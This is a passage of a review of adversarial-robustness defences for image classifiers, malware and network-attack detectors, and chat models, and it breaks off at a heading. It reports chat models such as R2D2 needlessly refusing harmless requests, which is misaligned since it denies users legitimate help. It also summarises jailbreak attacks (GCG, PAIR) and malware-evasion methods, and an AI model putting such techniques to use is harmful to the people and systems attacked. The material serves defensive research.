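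The CIFAR-100 results are less clear. Wang's group list HAT at 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.56% and 25.02% for their own ordinary adversarial training. HAT gains 2.6 points of clean accuracy but loses 1.3 points of robustness, so it might only be trading one for the other.

### A different attack for each example

HAT still treats all training images in much the same way. Other methods adjust the training for each image according to its distance from the boundary, but they differ in how. GAIRAT and MAIL give more weight to images near the boundary, because these are the easiest to attack. MMA gives each image its own perturbation budget, so images near the boundary face weaker attacks. TE discourages the network from memorising difficult images by penalising sudden changes in its predictions for them.

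Wang and colleagues collected published results for these methods on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, with weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| MMA | 85.50% | 37.20% |
| GAIRAT | 78.70% | 37.70% |
| MAIL | 79.50% | 39.60% |
| TE | 82.04% | 50.12% |

MMA gains two points of clean accuracy but loses more than 12 points of robustness. GAIRAT and MAIL are worse on both measures. The results come from several papers, so small differences mean little, but a ten-point gap is probably real.

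*Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (Ge, 2023) still gives some support for treating images differently from one another. It reports that the examples that contribute mainly to accuracy are distinct from those that contribute mainly to robustness. A method might therefore be able to improve either accuracy or robustness without harming the other.

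### Robust Alignment

Wang and colleagues tested this on images near the decision boundary. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and defined a boundary example as an image that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. They then weakened or removed the training attack on these images only.

Weakening the attack on boundary examples improved clean accuracy and barely changed robust accuracy. Weakening it on all the other correctly classified images greatly reduced robustness. Wang's group conclude that full-strength attacks on boundary examples complicate the decision boundary without helping the network resist attacks on new images.

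A simpler explanation is that boundary examples are few. The paper's ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 loses about 31 points of accuracy under PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. If accuracy falls evenly as the budget grows, only about 3% of test images would change class at a tenth of that budget. Changing how the network trains on such a small group might hardly affect robustness, whichever images were in it. Weakening the attack on an equal number of randomly chosen images would be a useful control.

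The group also propose a new goal for the network's representations, which they call robust alignment:

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ × (h(x + Δ) − h(x))

Here h(x) is the representation of an image, Δ is the full adversarial change, and μ is any number from 0 to 1. Half of the change should move the representation half as far as the full change does, in the same direction. Most of the representation methods described earlier try to stop the representation from moving at all. Wang and colleagues argue that a network's representation can change gradually as long as the predicted class stays the same.

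Their training method, RAAT, does not impose this equation directly. It makes two changes to adversarial training:

1. If an attack at 0.8/255 is enough to cause a misclassification, the network trains on that weak attack. Otherwise, it trains on the usual attack at 8/255.
2. The program makes two randomly cropped and flipped versions of each photograph, attacks both, and blends the attacked images. A penalty then encourages the prediction for the blend to match the same blend of the two clean predictions.

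For example, the network might give "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one clean version and 0.7 on the other. For an equal blend of the attacked versions, the target is the average, 0.8. This resembles mixup, except that both images come from the same photograph.

Each change improved clean and robust accuracy when tested on its own, but this is only weak evidence for the theory. The first also weakens the attack on images the network misclassifies without an attack, so the benefit may not come from boundary examples. The second compares attacked images with clean predictions, so it still discourages predictions from changing under attack. Wang's group prove a link between the penalty and smoother predictions, but only for a vanishingly small perturbation budget.

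The table compares RAAT with ordinary adversarial training and with Cons-AT, an earlier method from Tack and colleagues that encourages the model to make similar predictions for two attacked versions of the same photograph. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Images and network | Ordinary adversarial training | Cons-AT | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
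| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.42% / 47.72% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 86.90% / 50.83% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 60.84% / 27.74% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.54% / 17.60% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
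| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 50.12% / 20.64% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

RAAT beats ordinary adversarial training on both measures in five of the six rows, which suggests a real but small shift of the curve. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it recovers 0.8 points of clean accuracy but remains about nine points below the 93.02% that an ordinary ResNet-18 scores in VanillaBench. On the ResNet-18s, the differences between RAAT and Cons-AT are about as large as the variation between runs.

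Wang and colleagues also compare RAAT with nine published methods on CIFAR-100, using the average of clean and robust accuracy. RAAT has the highest average, but six of the nine methods beat it on either clean or robust accuracy.

These gains have not been tested against an attack designed for RAAT. The finished model is an ordinary network, so AutoAttack is a reasonable test, but the gains shrink under stronger attacks. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, RAAT's advantage in robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training was 3.2 points under 100-step PGD and 1.2 points under AutoAttack.

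### The earlier work on failed defences

The idea of letting representations change gradually came from *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025). Wang and Liu measured how far an attack moved a network's class scores, or logits. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the logits moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. An ordinary network tested with random noise showed the opposite pattern.

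Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training puts too much emphasis on keeping predictions constant on difficult images, which leaves the boundary too close to them. But an image near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it, so we should expect small movements among successful attacks. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the final prediction was wrong, even if the network had already misclassified the clean image. Given the accuracies in the table above, this would apply to roughly a third of the "successes".

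Their method, RPAT, encourages the size of the change in the representation to be proportional to the attack. Robust alignment also requires the direction to stay the same. The later paper lists RPAT at 82.27% clean accuracy and 50.75% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a negligible gain over the 82.09% and 50.72% reached by ReBAT, a strong 2023 method. Adding the RAAT changes to ReBAT gave a larger improvement, to 82.76% and 51.65%.

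### Combining a robust network with an ordinary one

All of these methods ask one network to be both accurate and robust. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, instead combine two networks that other people have already trained, one for each purpose. For each class, the combined model calculates

mixed probability = (1 − α) × ordinary network's probability + α × robust network's probability

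where α is at least 0.5. The class with the highest mixed probability is the prediction.

This works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. An attack lowers their confidence, but a correct prediction on an attacked image still tends to be more confident than a mistake on a clean one. In contrast, an attack often makes an ordinary network almost completely confident in the wrong class.

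Bai's group therefore ignore the ordinary network's confidence and give its chosen class a probability of 1. They do this by dividing the network's logits by a "temperature" of zero, which in effect makes the highest score infinitely larger than the rest. Three examples show what happens to a photograph of a cat when α is 0.6.

| Photograph | Ordinary network | Robust network | Mixed probabilities |
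|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Cat 1 | Dog 0.55, cat 0.35 | Cat 0.61, dog 0.33 |
| Attacked | Truck 1 | Cat 0.85, truck 0.05 | Cat 0.51, truck 0.43 |
| Attacked | Truck 1 | Cat 0.60, truck 0.20 | Truck 0.52, cat 0.36 |

In the first row, the robust network is wrong but has low confidence, so the ordinary network's correct answer is chosen. In the second, the robust network is confident enough for its answer to be chosen over the ordinary network's. In the third, the robust network is right but not confident enough, so the attack succeeds. With these settings, the robust network's answer is chosen only if the robust network scores it more than (1 − α)/α, or 0.67, above the ordinary network's answer.

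MixedNUTS adjusts the robust network's logits with a nonlinear formula to prevent failures like the third. The formula increases the difference between confident and uncertain predictions without changing the class the robust network predicts. It has only three parameters, set by a search that maximises clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy above a chosen level. Neither network needs further training.

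| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best vanilla model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.19% | 69.71% | −4.31 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 83.08% | 41.80% | −13.00 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 81.48% | 58.50% | −9.52 |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 7.86 points higher clean accuracy than the best single robust network of the time and only 0.87 points lower robust accuracy. Lowering β in TRADES gives a far worse trade-off on CIFAR-10.

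Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest gap in clean accuracy to the best vanilla model on CIFAR-10, 4.27 points. However, that gap corresponds to the 95.23% clean accuracy of adaptive smoothing, an earlier model from Bai's group that also mixes two networks but requires additional training. The gap for MixedNUTS is 4.31 points.

The improvement requires more computation, because both networks have to process every input, attacked or not. If they are the same size, this doubles the work. Some of the clean accuracy also comes from extra data. On ImageNet, for example, MixedNUTS can use an ordinary network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection. The combined system and a single robust network therefore use different resources, but comparing them is still useful to someone who already has the ordinary and robust networks.

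A temperature of zero also masks gradients, as rounding pixel values does. Bai and colleagues designed adaptive attacks to get around this and used them alongside AutoAttack. MixedNUTS kept most of its robustness under these attacks, so its results are better supported than those of RAAT or HAT. But Bai and colleagues designed both the defence and the adaptive attacks, and Tramèr's group found that attacks designed by a defence's own developers often miss a weakness.

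### Setting a limit on lost accuracy first

Another approach is to set a limit on the loss of clean accuracy, then look for the most robust model within that limit. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, did this for models that work out where a photograph was taken by finding similar photographs with known locations. They measured accuracy as top-1 recall, the share of photographs for which the model's first match comes from the right place.

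Kira's group started with two pretrained models, SuperVLAD and BoQ. An attack with a budget of only 1/255 reduced the recall of both to 0.2% or less. Before running any experiments, the group decided to accept a loss of at most five points of clean recall. They tested each model every three epochs during training and kept the most robust version that stayed within this limit.

The ARAFT method fine-tunes a pretrained model with three losses. The first is the model's original loss on clean images. The second trains the model to match an attacked photograph more closely to the least similar image of the same place than to images of other places. The third, called the anchor, is the FARE loss, which keeps the fine-tuned model's description of an attacked photograph close to the original model's description of the clean one.

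Robust recall below is the average recall under attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. Plain adversarial training uses the same attack, but with a simpler ranking loss and no anchor.

| Training and limit on lost clean recall | Robust recall, SuperVLAD | Robust recall, BoQ |
|---|---|---|
| ARAFT, 5 points | 47.3% | 55.3% |
| Plain adversarial training, 5 points | No trained version qualified | No trained version qualified |
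| Plain adversarial training, 10 points | 21.7% | 28.7% |
| Plain adversarial training, no limit | 56.1% | 58.3% |

ARAFT lost 4.6 points of clean recall on SuperVLAD and 4.7 on BoQ. Plain adversarial training became more robust than ARAFT only after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points, respectively. ARAFT therefore improves the trade-off between robustness and clean recall when the loss of recall is small, but plain adversarial training is better if a large loss is acceptable.

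The anchor seems to account for most of the reduction in lost clean accuracy. In a version of ARAFT without it, no checkpoint stayed within the limit. Doubling the anchor's weight reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 4.6 to 3.7 points but also lowered robust recall from 47.3% to 44.3%, so the weight can be used to adjust the trade-off between the two.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to plain adversarial training, because Kira's group tuned the learning rate for that method but kept the weight of the adversarial loss at 1. A smaller weight might have produced a model within the five-point limit, though perhaps that model would not have been very robust.

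AutoAttack targets classifiers, so they designed attacks on the ranking of matches and gave the attacker full access to the model. Increasing the number of attack steps from 100 to 500 did not change SuperVLAD's recall on the collection they checked. An attack at about 32/255 reduced recall to zero, as expected without gradient masking. They did not try gradient-free attacks or attacks transferred from other models.

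The five-point limit did not hold beyond the photographs from Copenhagen and San Francisco on which Kira and colleagues had measured the loss. On four other test collections, clean recall fell by an average of 12.3 points for SuperVLAD and 13.6 for BoQ. The two models lost only 1.6 and 2.5 points on one collection, but 17 to 24 points on two others with large changes of season or lighting. Fine-tuning without any attack also reduced clean recall by up to 6.5 points, so training against attacks accounts for most of the drop but not all. Kira's group advise measuring the loss on photographs from the places where the system will operate.

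## Do these defences work for malware and network-attack detectors?

Adversarial training can make malware detectors much harder to evade if it uses changes that real attackers can make. Most of this protection disappears once attackers can make new kinds of changes. Developers can also restrict a detector so that adding material to a file never makes it look safer. This stops every attack that only adds material, but the detector catches considerably less malware. The evidence for network-attack detectors is weaker.

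### Feature space and problem space

Altering a photograph changes the pixel values that an image classifier receives. A malware detector, however, usually receives only a summary of a program, such as a list of the permissions the program requests and the functions it calls. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of possible summaries the feature space and the set of real programs the problem space.

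Every program has a summary, but many summaries match no working program. Pierazzi's group list four requirements for a realistic attack:

- the attacker has a practical way to make the change;
- the program still does what it did before;
- it looks plausible to a person who inspects it;
- the change survives automatic processing, such as the removal of unused code.

Adding one function call to malware may require other code, which adds features the attacker didn't choose. But the altered program doesn't have to resemble the original, so malware has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes in images.

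A defence that looks robust in feature space can fail against real programs. Sec-SVM, an Android malware detector, spreads its weights evenly over many features so an attacker has to change more of them. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, an ordinary linear detector caught 5,330 (89.5%) and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69.0%). Pierazzi's group then attacked the apps that each detector had caught, with full knowledge of the detector, by adding code from harmless apps. They evaded both detectors whenever their software managed to produce a modified app.

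Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, but most apps still took less than 100 seconds to modify. It gave no protection against this attack in return for its lower detection rate. The choice of threshold may explain part of the gap in detection, since Pierazzi et al. had capped the loss of AUROC at 2%.

### Why false alarms matter more than accuracy

Most apps and network connections are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that a detector flags) can produce many false alarms. About 10% of the apps in Hypercube, a large collection from Google Play, are malware. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes this proportion as realistic. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 apps with the same proportion of malware and catches 900 of the 1,000 malicious ones.

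| False-positive rate | False alarms | Accuracy | Share of alerts that are correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 98.1% | 91% | 90 |
| 5% | 450 | 94.5% | 67% | 77 |

Accuracy falls by less than four points, but a third of the alerts are now wrong. A detector that never raised an alert would still be 90% accurate. Malware researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision P (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall R (the share of malware caught):

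F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The problem gets worse as malware becomes rarer. If one app in 1,000 were malicious, a detector with the same recall and a false-positive rate of 1% would raise about 11 false alarms for every correct alert.

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that earlier attempts at adversarial retraining raised false-positive rates or severely reduced accuracy.

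### Training on programs that cannot exist

Gradient attacks such as PGD are fast, but they often produce feature lists that no working program could have. Training on these lists can lower clean accuracy for no benefit. For example, malware that makes money by sending paid text messages needs permission to send them. A gradient attack might delete that permission from the feature list, and training on the result would teach the detector to rely less on it. The detector would lose useful evidence and gain nothing, because the malware can't work without the permission.

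Such training can also fail against real attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained detectors on unrealistic examples and tested them against realistic attacks. This worked well for traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) but brought little or no benefit for Windows malware, however many examples they used.

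They explain the difference by comparing how the attacks change the features. Unrealistic examples help when they shift the features in the same direction as real attacks and by about as much. In the malware experiments, their shifts were much smaller and in other directions. But realistic examples are slow to generate. One malware example took 45.3 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD.

*Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings* (2021) compared training detectors on altered internal representations with training them on text strings generated from those representations. Both methods lowered clean accuracy. At similar clean accuracy, the detectors trained on the generated strings were generally more robust.

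In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) used only feasible changes to harden a machine-learning component of a commercial antivirus product. The component examines reports of what a program does when it runs. Over several rounds of attack and retraining, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. That result covers the changes used in training, and they warn that adversarial training can reduce robustness to other attacks.

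### Hardening detectors with a learned attack

McFadden's group tested whether the choice of attack affects how well this kind of training works. Their attack, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning to develop a general policy for choosing changes to an app. They compared it with APG, the attack from Pierazzi's group, which works on each app separately and always picks the change that most lowers the malware score. Both attacks used the same collection of code fragments from harmless apps and had full access to the detector.

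They hardened seven Android detectors over 15 rounds. In each round, they attacked each detector, added the successful examples to its training data and retrained it. The evasion rates below are the share of previously detected malware that each attack got past the detector, averaged over the seven detectors.

| Training | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by APG | F1, first month | F1, average over three years |
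|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | – | – | 80.4 | 26.7 |
| Hardened with REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8 | 29.5 |
| Hardened with APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3 | 27.8 |

Hardening detectors with REPLICANT protects them against both REPLICANT and APG, even though they were not trained on APG. Detectors hardened with APG are still very exposed to REPLICANT.

Two linear detectors account for most of the difference in APG's success rate between hardening with REPLICANT and hardening with APG. Even after one of them was hardened with APG, APG still evaded it every time. Averaged over the other five detectors, APG succeeds 19% of the time after hardening with REPLICANT and 20% after hardening with APG. REPLICANT's advantage as a training method is therefore mainly that it protects against learned attacks like itself.

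McFadden and colleagues attribute this advantage to diversity. APG always makes the same choices for a given app and detector, so its examples cover few of the possible combinations of changes. REPLICANT makes partly random choices while it learns, and the training set includes successful examples from the whole learning process. This explanation is plausible, but REPLICANT may also supply more examples. Training on equal numbers of examples that differ in variety would separate the two effects.

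The effect of hardening on clean performance varies widely. Hardening with REPLICANT lowered Sec-SVM's first-month F1 from 78.7 to 60.8, but slightly raised that of DeepDrebin, a neural network, from 79.4 to 80.1. For most detectors, the loss from hardening is small compared with the decline over time as apps and malware change. Without updates, the average F1 over three years is below 30 with or without hardening. The hardened detectors do slightly better over that period, perhaps because the altered malware makes their training data more varied.

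### New changes and new malware

Robustness also depends on which changes the defender anticipated. McFadden's group repeated the hardening with half of the code fragments. REPLICANT evaded the resulting detectors 8.7% of the time when it was limited to the same half, but 91.3% of the time when it could use the full collection. The extra fragments were the same general kind of change, so a fairly modest addition to the attacker's options can undo the defence.

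To deal with changes in malware, they updated each detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because it was least certain about them. One version, robust active learning, also added new adversarial examples each month.

| Training | F1, average over three years | Evasion by REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening or updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Hardening once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
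| Hardening once, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates gradually reduce the robustness gained from hardening, while updates that include adversarial examples preserve it and lower F1 by less than one point. But these evasion rates come from attack policies that stayed fixed after the initial training period, which is probably why detectors hardened once show 0.1% evasion in this test and 9.9% in the earlier one. An attacker who kept retraining would probably evade all the defended versions more often.

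### Monotonic detectors

Choosing different features can also be a defence. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to do this. A developer can train any classifier using only features that are hard for an attacker to change. Or the developer can use features that an attacker can only increase, and train a monotonic classifier, whose malware score never falls when a feature increases.

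For example, a linear detector might add 3 to an app's score for a suspicious permission, subtract 1 for each of several common harmless components, and flag any app with a score above zero. Malware with the permission scores 3, but adding four harmless components lowers this to −1. A monotonic detector can't subtract anything, so the score can't fall below 3 whatever the attacker adds.

The drawback is that a harmless app with the same permission also scores 3. The ordinary detector could clear it because of its harmless components, but the monotonic one raises a false alarm. Setting the threshold higher to avoid this would make the detector miss the malware too.

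An early monotonic detector for Windows malware had a detection rate about 13% lower on average, and Pierazzi and colleagues say it also had a high false-positive rate. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) measured the loss in clean accuracy for several Android detectors over 30 months, with monthly updates. The evasion rates are for APG with full access to the detector.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | Evasion, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Evasion, monotonic |
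|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 100% | 23.6 | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 100% | 23.9 | 0% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 100% | 13.1 | 0% |
| Herzog's design | 48.1 | 96.5% | 38.4 | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because no addition can lower the score. The monotonic versions lose between a fifth and two thirds of their F1.

The monotonic version of Herzog's design, MalSets, loses the smallest share of the four. It converts every feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position, so an added feature can raise a value but never lower it. The final score is a weighted sum of these values, with no negative weights. MalSets can also use features that first appeared after training, which most Android detectors don't. This helps because a monotonic detector can't separate malware from a harmless app that has all the same features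 and more. Herzog found this overlap in 32% of malware when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it uses all features.

Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends partly on how quickly analysts label attacked apps. Herzog and colleagues tested an attacker who modified every malicious app, with some of the modified apps included in the monthly updates and correctly labelled. The ordinary version of their design kept an F1 of 36.7, only 1.7 points below MalSets. Its F1 fell to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep apps from being selected for labelling. MalSets therefore scores 1.7 to 8.1 points higher than the ordinary version when all malware is attacked, but 9.7 points lower when none is.

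*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one if its features are processed suitably. Requiring monotonicity therefore doesn't, in principle, rule out any robust detector, and better features might reduce the loss further.

Monotonic detectors protect only against attacks that add features. An attacker who can remove suspicious features without breaking the malware can still lower the detector's score, and Herzog's group did not test such attacks. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* notes that deletions often take an attacker little effort, and its method trains classifiers to withstand both insertions and deletions.

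### A black-box test on network traffic

In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for attacks in traffic from internet-connected devices. The detectors learn continuously, one traffic record at a time. Adversarial training updated them on each clean record and then on an altered copy. The two best detectors were ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models.

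| Ensemble | Clean, ordinary | Attacked, ordinary | Clean, adversarially trained | Attacked, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | 99.6% | 83.4% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 99.4% | 91.4% | 99.3% | 98.5% |

The attacked scores are for the highest attack budget, 1.00, which allowed the attacker to change every measurement in a record. But the attack tried only two new values for each measurement and kept a change only if it caused a mistake by itself. Because it never combined changes, raising the budget from 0.10 to 1.00 made no difference to the scores. Nwokoye and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of difference reflects a limited search and doesn't prove robustness.

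The attack was also black-box. A white-box attacker could have used the model's internals to find harmful combinations of changes, so resisting a well-designed white-box attack is much better evidence of robustness than resisting a black-box attack that makes a few queries per measurement.

The test has other weaknesses. It used records the detectors had been trained on, all from one dataset, and didn't check whether the altered records could occur in real traffic. The accuracies also don't show how many of the mistakes were false alarms.

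The loss of clean accuracy is probably larger than the table suggests. Nwokoye's group also tracked accuracy during training by testing each detector on every clean record before training it on that record. By this measure, the adversarially trained ensembles were less accurate than the ordinary ones, and their accuracy varied more over time.

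## Do these defences work for language models?

Adversarial training and representation training make chat models much less likely to answer harmful requests under the attacks their developers tried, usually with a small loss on general benchmarks. They can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which those benchmarks often don't detect. Later tests have shown that many published robustness figures were too high. For text classifiers, a similar kind of training slightly improves clean scores, but there is little evidence that it stops attackers.

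### How text differs from images

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only replace, add or delete whole tokens. PGD's small steps therefore don't work directly on text. The attacker also can't try every combination, because a list of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 ways to add ten tokens to a prompt.

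Text, like malware, has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit used for images. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" changes one token and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can change every token and keep the meaning the same. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that it is hard to replace words automatically without changing the correct answer, because a word's meaning depends on its context.

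A chat model can err by giving a harmful answer that its developer trained it to withhold, or by needlessly refusing a harmless request. Researchers measure the first error with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack. This rate doesn't count needless refusals, so a useless model that refused every request would get a perfect score of zero.

For language models, the counterparts of clean accuracy are therefore scores on general benchmarks and the share of harmless requests that the model answers. Two common benchmarks are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, in which another language model grades answers out of 10.

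### Text classifiers and FreeLB

The first layer of a language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be changed by small amounts, so PGD works on embeddings much as it does on pixels. FreeLB uses this to fine-tune text classifiers. It attacks the embeddings in several steps, computes a gradient for the model's weights at each step, and averages these gradients into one update. Training on every step this way takes almost no more computation than ordinary PGD training.

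FreeLB improved clean scores on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. It raised the average score of BERT-base, a widely used model, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of RoBERTa-large, a larger model, from 88.5 to 88.8.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points, but adversarial training with FreeLB raised RoBERTa's scores on clean text. Zhu and colleagues think FreeLB helps because a model that is less sensitive to small changes in embeddings generalises better to new text. Their results also suggest that it reduces overfitting, as AdvProp seems to do for images, because the gain was larger on the task with less training data. RoBERTa's score rose from 67.57 to 71.12 on a grammar task with 8,500 training examples, but only from 90.2 to 90.6 on a task with 393,000.

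The attacks were also very mild. In one robustness test, the worst change found raised the ordinary model's loss by a median of only 0.0005. By contrast, an attack at 8/255 reduces an ordinary image network's accuracy to about zero, so resisting it may require giving up useful features. A text model has little need to give up such features if the changes barely affect it.

Swapping one word for another can move its embedding much further than a small perturbation budget allows. An attacker who changes embeddings within such a budget therefore can't reproduce every change to the text, although Zhu's group call this attacker strictly stronger than one who changes text because most altered embeddings match no real word. They did not test their training method, FreeLB, against altered text, and their stated aim was generalisation rather than security.

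FreeLB remains in use, though methods that train faster can perform as well. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that FreeLB and a simpler penalty for inconsistent predictions both scored 57.53 on a logical reasoning task. The team chose the penalty for their larger model because training with it took less time.

### Adversarial training on a chat model's embeddings

R2D2, an early form of adversarial training for chat models, trained on attacks made of real text, which was extremely slow. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attacked the embeddings instead. This reduced the number of passes through the model needed to make one adversarial example from 2,570 to 20, and the time for one weight update from 1,568 seconds to 3.2.

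Their first method, CAT, looks for a small change to a harmful prompt's embeddings that makes a harmful answer more likely. It then trains the model with a loss in three parts:

- the "toward" loss rewards a refusal of the attacked prompt;
- the "away" loss penalises the harmful answer to it;
- the utility loss rewards good answers to ordinary requests.

Ignoring the weights on each part, the first two add up to

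−ln(probability of the refusal) + ln(probability of the harmful answer)

If these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, the loss is 1.10. Training might change them to 0.9 and 0.01, which lowers the loss to −4.50. Reducing the harmful answer's probability further, to 0.0001, lowers the loss to −9.10 but barely changes what the model does. The away loss can therefore dominate training. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models with an extreme away loss stopped answering harmless requests, so they added cut-offs to both losses.

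Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests for training. It trains the model to raise the likelihood of the refusal relative to the harmful answer by a fixed factor over the original model, about 7.4 at the usual setting. Exceeding this target raises the loss, which limits any drift towards refusing everything.

The table shows results for three small chat models. GCG uses gradients to search for text to add to a prompt, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt.

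| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
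| Zephyr-7B, original | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| R2D2 | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |

Adversarial training on embeddings clearly provides some protection against attacks that use real text. The attacks used in training seem to be responsible, because fine-tuning Phi-3-Mini and Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attacks left GCG about as successful as before. But protection against GCG doesn't guarantee protection against PAIR, as the CAT versions of Phi-3-Mini and Mistral show.

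These figures are also imprecise. Each attack used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate could be as high as about 7% even where the result was 0%. There were also 40 harmless requests, which would give scores in multiples of 2.5%, so the 99% for Zephyr can't be exactly right. The paper's text also gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40% instead of 60%.

### How benchmarks hide needless refusals

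R2D2 has the highest MMLU score of the Zephyr and Mistral models in the table, yet it refused more than half of the harmless requests. Researchers usually run MMLU without the chat formatting that can trigger refusals. When Xhonneux's group asked 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, R2D2 refused 308 and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, while the original models refused none.

R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way. The group wrote their 40 harmless requests in the same style to expose this problem.

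### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs the values in a model's inner layers during training. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They reasoned that inner layers represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so perturbing them might remove a harmful behaviour more thoroughly.

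The attack changes four layers spread through the network, each within its own L2 budget, to make a particular harmful answer more likely. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite these changes. For Llama-3-8B, a further penalty keeps predictions on ordinary conversations close to the original model's.

The middle column below shows refusal training, which uses the same kind of loss but no attack. The last column adds attacks on the embeddings and the inner layers.

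| Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench | 8.39 | 8.36 | 8.29 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Average success, six tests | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |

Refusal training alone accounts for about three quarters of the drop in average attack success, with no noticeable loss in performance. Adding the attacks to training reduces the remaining successes by more than two thirds and reverses the increase under PAIR, but lowers the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The Llama-3 experiment doesn't separate the effect of the latent attacks from that of the embedding attacks.

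Sheshadri and colleagues used an automatic grader to count successful attacks. When they checked its decisions by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it counted as successful had failed, so the true success rates may be lower.

### Representation rerouting

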